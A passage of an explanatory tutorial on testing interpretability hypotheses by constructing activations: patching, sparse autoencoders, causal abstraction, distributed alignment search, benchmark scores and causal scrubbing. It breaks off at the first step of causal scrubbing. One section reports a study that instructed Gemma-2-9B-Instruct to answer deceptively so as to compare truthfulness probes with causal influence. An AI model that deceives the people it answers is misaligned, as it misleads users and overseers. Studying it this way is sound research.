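# Building Activations from Proposed Parts to Test Explanations of Neural Networks

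## What it means to test an explanation by building internal states

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages, each of which computes vectors of numbers, called activations, that later stages take as input. Training sets the network's parameters automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up following. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out this procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into decomposing the network, describing what the parts do, and validating the description.

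One way to test an explanation is to build something from it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which researchers replaced the parts of a curve detector in an image network with simple handcrafted ones. The same idea works for activations. If an explanation lists the parts of an activation, a researcher can combine them, replace the real activation with the resulting vector, and check whether the network still behaves as before.

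### Activations in a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector that encodes the token and its position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

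$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. Unrolling it from the bottom of the stack gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last token into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

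The architecture guarantees that the residual stream is a sum over components, but the claim that it is a sum over meaningful parts, such as one vector for a person's name and another for that name's place in the sentence, is a hypothesis that can be wrong. The sum also affects what a replacement can show, because overwriting the output of one attention head leaves every other term in place, and information can still reach the model's output through those terms. Overwriting the whole residual stream at one token blocks most of these routes, though later heads can still bring in information from other tokens.

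### The running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification, a task that much of the later work reuses. In an example from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and not the repeated name "John", which is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and ran them through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

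Their main measure is the logit difference: the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference in logits equals a difference in log-probabilities, so 3.56 makes "Mary" about $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ times as probable as "John". Even so, the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task and measured an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. This is probably lower than 99.3% because the model had to give the right answer, not just rank it above the subject.

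Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference because it cancels whatever raises both names' logits equally, such as components that predict that some name comes next. It also registers partial effects that leave the top answer unchanged. However, the logit difference can move toward "Mary" even when nothing has been restored. This happens if an intervention starts from a run in which "John" is the likely answer and simply damages the network, pushing all its probabilities closer together. Checking each name's own logit as well helps detect this.

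### Patching and ablation

Patching means running a network while overwriting a chosen activation with another value. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard form, which takes three runs. The clean run uses the sentence above, and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run uses a similar sentence with a different answer, such as one where Mary gives the book and "John" is the correct answer. The patched run uses the corrupted sentence but overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. If the output moves toward "Mary", the patched activation carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

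Swapping activations between the two sentences reveals nothing about what they have in common. Both are in English and both call for a name, so their activations already agree on those features and the swap doesn't change them. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from a prompt about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while swapping in activations from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language.

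Ablation is patching done to remove information. The researcher sets the activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results in practice. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on an activation's average as if it were a constant. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes what varies between inputs, so a head that outputs names still outputs something name-like, but no particular name. The choice of inputs to average over also matters. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, because one name always occurs twice in the task's own sentences, and averaging over those would have preserved the duplication that the task depends on.

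### How a sparse autoencoder writes an activation

A researcher can propose parts by hand or have an algorithm find them. The most common algorithm is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model trained to rewrite activations using a large dictionary of vectors. For an activation $a$, it first computes a strength $f_j$ for every dictionary entry and then adds up the entries. In the notation of Makelov and colleagues, slightly condensed,

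$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{a} = b_{dec} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

Here $b_{dec}$ is a fixed bias vector, the $d_j$ are the dictionary vectors, each of length 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is a dictionary entry together with its strength on a given input. Training minimises the squared distance between $a$ and $\hat{a}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty makes most strengths zero on any one input, even though the dictionary has far more entries than the activation has dimensions.

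For example, suppose that in two dimensions the bias is (1, 0), one active latent has direction (0, 1) and strength 2, and another has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 1. The reconstruction is (1, 0) + (0, 2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 2.8). If the real activation was (1.7, 2.6), the error term (real minus reconstructed) is (0.1, −0.2). Whether that error is harmless depends on what the later layers do with those two directions, not just on its size.

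### The test in four steps

The later layers themselves can supply the answer. The test runs as follows.

1. State a decomposition: which parts make up the activation at a given place, and how they combine.
2. Build the activation that the decomposition predicts for a particular input.
3. Insert it in place of the real one and let the rest of the network run normally.
4. Compare the output with the original output, or with the change that the hypothesis predicts.

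In the running example, a researcher might propose that an attention head's output at the last token is the sum of an average vector and three others, which represent the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which name came first. For the Mary and John sentence, the researcher replaces the head's output with this sum and checks whether the logit difference stays near its original value. The researcher then swaps the "Mary" vector for an "Alice" vector. If the proposal is right, the model's output should move toward "Alice" about as much as it would if the researcher had inserted the head's real output from a sentence about Alice and John.

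Both comparisons are worth making, because an output can stay the same after a replacement either when the new vector is right or when the network hardly uses that location for the task. A predicted change in the output rules out the second possibility, since a location with no influence on the output could not have caused it.

### Copying, recombining and constructing

The activation to be inserted can come from three sources, and they differ in how much the researcher has to know.

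Copying a whole recorded activation requires only a claim about where relevant information is. For example, a researcher who patches a head's output from one sentence into another is claiming that the output contains something relevant. The researcher doesn't have to say what it is, because the copy includes everything in the output, even the parts nobody has understood. The copied vector is also one that the network really produced.

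Recombination takes one piece of an activation from one run and the rest from another, as in an interchange intervention on a single variable. The researcher has to specify the boundary between the pieces and assume that they are separable, so that the "Mary" piece works equally well with different subjects. If the boundary is in the wrong place, the transplanted piece includes unwanted information or omits some of the information about the name. The contents of each piece still come from the network.

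To build an activation from the hypothesis alone, the researcher has to produce the entire vector, with every direction and length, using only a description of the input (indirect object Mary, subject John, Mary first) and values fitted beforehand on other inputs. The constructed activation must include even what two recorded activations have in common, which swapping them would leave unchanged and therefore untested. Anything the hypothesis omits is missing from the vector, and the output gets worse if the network needed it.

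SAE reconstructions fall between recombination and full construction. The dictionary is fixed in advance, but the encoder computes the latents' strengths from the activation that the reconstruction will replace. A good result shows that a few dictionary vectors can carry the information, but not that anyone could have predicted from the sentence which latents would be active, or how strongly.

### Why reading information out is not enough

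Probing is an older method that takes less work. Researchers train a simple classifier to predict some property of the input from an activation. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states the usual objection that the network may never use the information the probe picks up.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far the information present in a model can differ from the information it uses. They trained their attention on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model that they had told to answer True/False questions deceptively. They ranked the latents of an SAE by alignment with a linear probe for truthfulness and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents. Ablating latents that ranked high on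 both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Part of this gap follows from the design, because the researchers chose the shared latents partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked latents on one half of the statements and tested on the other. Still, a latent's alignment with the probe was mostly a poor guide to its influence on the answer.

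Activations can also affect a network's prediction even when probes find little relevant information in them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens covering the objects flipped predictions, although probes found little count information there. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. The paper also notes that patching identifies which activations matter but not what information they carry. Constructing the activation helps with the limits of both probing and patching, because the researcher knows what went into the vector and can see from the output whether the network used it.

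### Sufficiency, necessity and the recovery score

A part is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when only that part's information remains, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when the part does. Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If a component C responds only when both A and B are intact, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary. But restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not bring the behaviour back, so A is not sufficient. If C instead responds when either one is intact, restoring A is sufficient, but A is not necessary because the behaviour survives corrupting A while B is still intact.

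Makelov and colleagues test reconstructions for sufficiency and necessity with two interventions. To test sufficiency, they replace the activation $a$ with its reconstruction $\hat{a}$. To test necessity, they remove the reconstruction and insert the average activation plus the error term, $\bar{a} + (a - \hat{a})$. If the reconstruction held everything relevant to the task, this should hurt performance as much as mean ablation. If it hurts performance less, the error term still contains information that the model can use.

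Results of this kind usually appear as a recovery score. With $m$ for the chosen measure, such as the logit difference,

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{baseline}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the constructed activation does no better than the baseline, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the untouched network. The researcher chooses the baseline, and this choice can change the score a great deal. The original logit difference is 3.56. Suppose, for illustration, that inserting a constructed activation yields 2.80.

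| Baseline | Baseline logit difference | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sentence in which Mary is the giver | −3.56 | 6.36 / 7.12 = 0.89 |
| No preference between the two names | 0 | 2.80 / 3.56 = 0.79 |
| Same activation, mean-ablated (illustrative value) | 1.80 | 1.00 / 1.76 = 0.57 |

The reconstruction falls short of the original by 0.76 in every row. In the corrupted sentence the names swap roles, so the expected logit difference is the original with its sign reversed, and the shortfall looks small against the distance from −3.56 to 3.56. Makelov and colleagues divide by the original logit difference in their sufficiency test, which amounts to a baseline of zero. Mean ablation is the most demanding baseline here. If the network still reaches 1.80 without the activation's information, other routes supply that much, and the reconstruction's score should not include it.

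Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. Zhao treats such values as a sign that the patched activation interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. Zhao adds that the score is meaningful only when the gap between original and baseline is not too small.

The baseline can change which parts of a network appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in two ways, by adding random noise to the vectors of key tokens and by swapping those tokens for similar ones. When they patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, noise produced peak effects two to five times as high as swapping did. On the indirect-object task, different attention heads appeared to matter depending on the method. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise causes part of the discrepancy by driving the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, and they recommend swapping tokens.

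## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A recovery score measures how much of a behaviour survives a patch, but a high score doesn't identify the computation that produces the behaviour. A stricter test starts from an algorithm the network might be following. The researcher works out what the algorithm would output if one of its intermediate values changed, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's. Causal abstraction is the theory of when an algorithm passes this test.

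### Two-digit addition as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from the others. Intervening on a variable means fixing its value instead of using its rule, then computing everything downstream as usual. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are the individual numbers in its activations and whose rules come from its weights. An algorithm for adding on paper is also a causal model, with far fewer variables.

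Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use the second kind of model to ask how language models add two-digit numbers. Write the first number's digits as $X_{10}$ and $X_1$ and the second's as $Y_{10}$ and $Y_1$. The algorithm computes a carry $C$ and then the answer:

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X_1 + Y_1 \geq 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \text{tens} = X_{10} + Y_{10} + C, \qquad \text{ones} = (X_1 + Y_1) \bmod 10.$$

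(The paper's own wording is "greater than 10", but 5 + 5 carries too.)

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on a base input while setting one variable to the value it takes on a source input. For example, suppose the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47. In the base input, the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source input, the carry is 0 and the answer is 77. If we run the base input with the carry set to 0, the ones digit is still 2, but the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the algorithm's answer changes from 42 to 32.

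To do the same to the network, the researcher has to propose where the carry is, for example in a certain part of the residual stream at the second number's token. The researcher runs 30 + 47, records that part, and inserts it while the network processes 17 + 25. An output of 32 supports the proposal, since the network couldn't get that wrong answer just by adding correctly. An output of 42 suggests that the swapped part doesn't matter, 37 suggests that it also contained the source's ones digit, and 77 suggests that it contained the whole answer.

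This is recombination in the sense used earlier. The researcher needs to know only that 30 + 47 has a carry of 0, not which numbers encode that carry.

### When an algorithm abstracts a network

The formal definition needs an alignment, which assigns to each variable of the algorithm a set of the network's variables and a function $\tau$ that translates their values. One such function might turn eight numbers in the residual stream into "carry = 0" or "carry = 1". Network variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm are left over. The algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of the network $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers,

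$$\tau\left(\mathcal{L}_i(x)\right) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(i)}\left(\tau(x)\right).$$

The left side is the translated result of intervening on the network. The right side is the result of running the algorithm on the translated input with the translated intervention. The two must be equal.

Nobody knows in advance how to translate the network's intermediate values into the algorithm's. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) derives the translation from the inputs. The algorithm computes a carry of 0 for 30 + 47, so whatever values the network produces at the proposed location for that input mean "carry = 0". If two inputs with different carries produce the same values there, no consistent translation exists and the abstraction fails. The translation is undefined for values that no input produces, so the definition covers only interventions that insert recorded values.

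Even a small task involves many such interventions. In one of the paper's examples, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the task is to decide whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a small network by hand so that the abstraction would hold exactly, and used a program to confirm that it did.

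Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this well, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. For a set $D$ of base and source pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\mathcal{L}_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\,\right],$$

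where $X$ is the variable under test, $\Pi$ is the part of the network aligned with it, and the arrow means "set to its value on input $s$". If every source were identical to its base, nothing would change in the swap and IIA would equal ordinary task accuracy. The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal. A set full of pairs with equal carries would give a high score to almost any location in a network that can add.

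The method came out of research on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) credit interchange interventions to a 2020 paper by Geiger, Richardson and Potts. They developed the technique into a three-stage procedure of proposing a causal model, searching for an alignment, and testing the alignment with interchange interventions. They applied the procedure to a dataset of sentence pairs with many quantifiers and negations, labeled by a known tree-shaped algorithm. A classifier built on BERT, an early transformer, reached 88% accuracy and partly reproduced the algorithm's structure. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46% and showed no such structure.

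The 2025 theory generalises this work. Earlier definitions gave each variable of the algorithm its own set of neurons (here, single coordinates of an activation). The new ones also allow an invertible transformation of the activations first, so that several variables can share neurons. The theory also treats IIA as one of many graded measures, which differ in how they compare outputs, which interventions they sample and how they average, so two IIA figures are comparable only if they come from similar samples of interventions. Geiger and colleagues describe activation patching, sparse autoencoders and causal scrubbing (which replaces activations with ones the hypothesis treats as equivalent) in the same terms.

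### Swapping directions instead of neurons

Networks have no particular reason to store one variable per neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to output "true" only when both are 1. Its two neurons compute

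$$h_1 = x_1 \cos 20° - x_2 \sin 20°, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20° + x_2 \cos 20°,$$

and it outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. The network is right on all four inputs. The natural hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the first input's value should give (1, 1), so the algorithm outputs "true". The neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Copying $h_1$ across gives (0.60, 0.94), and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". The hypothesis fails because $h_1$ also depends partly on the second input.

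That is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so an alignment that mixes the two variables has an IIA of 15/16, or about 94%. A network that always answered "false" would agree with the algorithm on 12 of the 16 pairs. An IIA means little without the score of an uninformative alignment on the same pairs for comparison.

Rotating the activations by 20° in the opposite direction fixes the problem. In the new coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), which are exactly the two inputs. Copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives neurons (0.60, 1.28). The sum minus 1.8 is 0.08, so the network outputs "true". With this alignment, the IIA is 100%.

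A distributed interchange intervention applies the same steps to an activation of any size:

1. Run the base and the source, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen location.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix $R$.
3. In the rotated base activation, overwrite the coordinates aligned with the variable with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Rotate back with $R^{-1}$, insert the result, and let the network finish processing the base.

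If $m$ is a vector with 1 for each coordinate to swap and 0 elsewhere, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, the inserted activation is

$$h^* = R^{-1}\left((1 - m) \circ R h_b + m \circ R h_s\right) = h_b + R^{-1}\left(m \circ R(h_s - h_b)\right).$$

The second form shows that the intervention adds the difference between source and base along the chosen directions and leaves all other directions unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, where the rotated space includes an extra subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. In practice, the unswapped coordinates contain everything the hypothesis doesn't mention, whether or not it affects behaviour. The base run supplies their values, so the test is easier than one that builds the whole activation.

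### Learning the rotation

For the small network the right rotation was known. For a real one, distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by gradient descent. The researcher fixes a location and a number of coordinates for each variable, then adjusts $R$ to minimise

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{CE}\left(\mathcal{L}_{R,\,s}(b),\; \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{R,s}(b)$ is the network's output distribution after the swap and CE is cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network gives more probability to the algorithm's answer. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. The training examples need labels only from the algorithm, which supplies the answer for any swap.

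Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network trained on the same task as in the shapes example, judging whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. They hypothesized that the network computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60 and the neuron-based alignment closest to the one DAS had learned reached 0.73. An alternative algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object stayed near 0.50, which is chance.

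They then tested whether the subspace for "the left pair is equal" encoded equality. The subspace might instead have encoded the two objects separately, with later layers comparing them, and swapping it would have had the same effect. So they kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one to find the first object's identity inside the subspace. The IIA was about 0.51, so the method did not find the identity there.

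The same check gave a different result for a BERT model that classified pairs of sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm computes whether the first word entails the second and whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, in layer 9. But a second rotation could split the "entailment" subspace into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the subspace was a "data structure" holding the two words, not a representation of the relation between them. Both networks had a perfect IIA, even though only one had computed its variable by that point.

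These scores come from the data used to train the rotations, and each is the best of three runs. The flexibility of DAS is also a concern. When the researchers ran it on random, untrained networks that solved the task only at chance, it could not raise the IIA of small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A search over enough directions can find some that produce the required output even in a network that has learned nothing. A swap may also produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

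### Price checking in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if a given price fell between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it was right 85% of the time. Because standard DAS needs a separate run for every subspace size, they developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. It starts with soft boundaries between the coordinates it swaps and those it keeps, and sharpens them during training. Alpaca's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries.

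The study compared four algorithms that all solve the task. The first checks whether the price is above the lower limit and uses the result as its only intermediate variable. The second adds a variable for the upper limit. The third computes the midpoint of the range and the price's distance from it, and the fourth stores the two limits as a single unit. These algorithms lead to different predictions about interventions. For example, under the first, setting "above the lower limit" to false for a price inside the range should change the answer to no, whatever the source input's midpoint was.

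| Proposed algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit only | at or above 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Lower and upper limits | at or above 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Distance from the midpoint | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Range as a single unit | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms reach the model's own task accuracy, which is roughly the ceiling because the model makes errors even without a swap. They are compatible, since the second contains the first. The other two do worse but are still above chance, as 0.72 is about halfway between their random baseline and task accuracy. A researcher who had tested only the midpoint algorithm might have thought it described the model fairly well. Comparing the hypotheses with each other gives stronger evidence than comparing them with the random baseline, because the search had the same freedom to fit all four,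 while the random rotations were not optimised.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

Every study described so far chose its own task, network and pairs, which makes it hard to compare methods. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to standardize these choices. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding a given variable inside a language model. It scores them mostly by IIA and counts only examples that the model gets right without intervention.

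The methods differ in the units they swap. The simplest copies the whole activation. Three others learn a mask that selects which units to copy, one from single neurons, one from principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and one from SAE latents. DAS is the only one that also learns the directions from the algorithm. The table gives some of the scores in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

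| Method | Position of the right option, Llama-3.1 8B | Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 78 (93) | 69 (77) | 52 (66) | 31 (37) |
| Mask over neurons | 57 (66) | 64 (69) | 52 (64) | 33 (45) |
| Mask over principal components | 65 (76) | 65 (78) | 47 (61) | 33 (45) |
| Mask over SAE latents | 56 (66) | 64 (73) | 41 (60) | 32 (46) |
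| Whole activation | 49 (69) | 52 (61) | 35 (46) | 30 (36) |

The first column comes from multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base and second in the source, and the source labels its options with different letters. Swapping in the source's position should make the model give the base's second letter, while swapping in the source's answer should make it give the source's letter. DAS separates these two variables well.

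The second column comes from RAVEL, a dataset about cities. Swapping in another city's continent should change the answer to "Paris is on the continent of" but not the answers about Paris's country and language. Copying all the information about the other city therefore fails on half of the prompts.

DAS had the best average on most variables, as expected for a method trained on the quantity being scored. Mueller and colleagues put more emphasis on the finding that, across the benchmark, SAE latents were mostly no better than plain neurons as units for swapping. SAEs are trained for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and neither requires a variable like "position of the right option" to correspond to a few latents.

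The carry has the lowest scores. Mueller and colleagues judge the Gemma results to be at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama, although Llama solves 95% of the additions and Gemma 74%. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a form that no rotation can isolate. The results probably differ between the models because Llama treats a two-digit number as a single token, while Gemma splits it into digits. It therefore remains unconfirmed that either model uses the addition algorithm people learn at school.

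The benchmark's addition pairs also show how much the choice of source matters. Half the pairs are random, and the rest keep part of the input the same. For example, the base 17 + 75 and the source 11 + 71 share their tens digits. Setting the carry to 0 in the base should change its answer from 92 to 82. But 82 is also the source's answer, so copying the entire activation could pass this test without isolating any carry, which only the random pairs can expose.

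For the Mary and John sentences, the benchmark tests a hypothesis about four attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the repeated name. The proposed variables are which name is the subject and its position in the sentence. Here the score is the squared difference between the algorithm's predicted logit difference and the network's actual one, so lower is better. DAS averaged 1.93 for position and 2.19 for the name, while swapping whole heads averaged 2.26 and 2.67. The square root of 1.93 is about 1.4 logits, which is large compared with the average logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on their own sentences.

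A competition at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to beat these baselines on hidden test data. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that only one team entered this track, with two nonlinear variants of DAS. The simpler variant raised the average on Llama's RAVEL variables from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. It scored 53 on the carry, compared with 54 for ordinary DAS. If a curved encoding were the only obstacle to finding the carry, we might expect a nonlinear method to help, but one attempt isn't conclusive.

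Even improvements in IIA are ambiguous when they come from a more flexible map. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible map may learn to compute the variable itself, and they cite a 2025 result that such maps can potentially find any feature, including ones the model lacks. The same IIA is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a more flexible map than when it comes from a rotation. Probing has a similar weakness, since a powerful classifier can learn a property that the network never computes.

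### What to do with an intermediate score

Many of these scores are well above chance but well below 100%. An IIA of 70% could mean that the algorithm is right for 70% of inputs, or that it is wrong throughout and happens to agree with the network that often. One response is to search for the largest set of inputs on which the abstraction holds perfectly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trace this approach to the earliest work on interchange interventions, but consider it too rigid because one failed swap excludes an input.

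They instead let different algorithms describe different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to test what each layer had computed. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, IIA declined gradually for every partial hypothesis, such as "the first two numbers are already summed", as if the network had progressed further on some inputs than on others.

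A combined model splits the inputs into groups and assigns an algorithm to each group. One option is a trivial algorithm that maps input directly to answer, which always fits but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs assigned to non-trivial algorithms. To build one, they first test every pair of inputs in both directions under every algorithm. For each algorithm, they then collect inputs greedily, starting with those that succeed in the most swaps, as long as the group's IIA stays at or above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group its algorithm and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs.

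They also ran the procedure on a Boolean logic task with 64 inputs. When they required an IIA of 100%, single algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs, while combinations covered 75% in one case and 88% in another. When they lowered the requirement to 80%, every algorithm, single or combined, covered all the inputs, so that threshold could not distinguish between the hypotheses on this task. The gains at 100% also warrant some caution because the same swaps were used to select and score the groups.

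Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, also sort inputs by whether swaps succeed, but they use the groups to find out what is wrong with a hypothesis. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if swapping in either direction gives the output that the algorithm predicts, for every variable under test. They link each such pair in a graph, and the abstraction holds exactly on a set of inputs if every input in the set is linked directly to every other. Finding the largest such set is computationally infeasible in general, so they grow sets greedily from ten well-connected starting inputs and accept a set if at least 98% of its pairs are consistent.

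The full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Sort the inputs into groups ("buckets") by interchange-consistency.
4. Train a classifier to predict the group of a new input from its properties or from the network's activations.

The last step addresses the problem of choosing and scoring a grouping on the same swaps, since a grouping that only reflects noise would not carry over to new inputs.

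Their first example is a GPT-2 small model trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons, each true half the time. They deliberately started with a crude hypothesis whose only variable is the final answer. At one location in layer 7, DAS gave this hypothesis an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs then split into two groups. In the first, "A and B" was false, so the answer was the same as C, and in the second, "A and B" was true. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them, which suggests that the location stores C and not the final answer.

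A short calculation supports this reading. Suppose the hypothesis named the wrong variable and the location stores only C. When C is true in the source, the algorithm and the network both give "true" after the swap. When C is false in the source, they agree only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, "A and B" is true a quarter of the time, so its values match with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8. The expected IIA is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 ≈ 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

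Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to identify A as a further component. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" and not "(A or C) and (B or C)", which is logically equivalent and so can't be distinguished from it by input-output behaviour.

They also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on prompts listing ten groups of related items, such as a person, a cup and a drink, followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the group's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were interchange-consistent. These mostly involved the first three groups and the last, which matches what earlier researchers had found by inspecting each position by hand. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a rule based on position alone, and 98% on those selected by a classifier using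 SAE latents. The hypothesis seems right for part of the input space, and the model presumably relies on something else for groups in the middle of the list.

High accuracy within a group can also give almost no evidence that the proposed algorithm holds there. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, but the IIA on new examples was only 14.3%. The procedure still found groups with an IIA of about 98%, one dominated by English-speaking cities and another by Spanish-speaking ones. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, and the answer would also be unchanged if the chosen directions had nothing to do with language. The second group in the logic example has the same flaw, because the right answer there is always "true". Before accepting that an algorithm holds on a set of inputs, a researcher should check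 that the set includes swaps that should change the output.

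## Causal scrubbing and tests of whether a circuit is sufficient

In an interchange intervention, a researcher changes one variable and predicts a new output. A researcher can also replace everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, all at once, and predict that the output will stay the same. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this second test into an algorithm that gives a whole explanation a single score.

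### How causal scrubbing works

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis consists of a graph $G$ of the network's computation, a simpler graph $I$ meant to explain it, and a map from the nodes of $I$ to nodes of $G$. The hypothesis implies only that two inputs are interchangeable at a node of $G$ if the corresponding node of $I$ has the same value on both. It doesn't specify how the network encodes that value. If $I$ leaves out a node of $G$, that node's activation can come from any input.

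The algorithm works backward from the output:

1. Pick a reference input, whose correct answer will be used to score the output.
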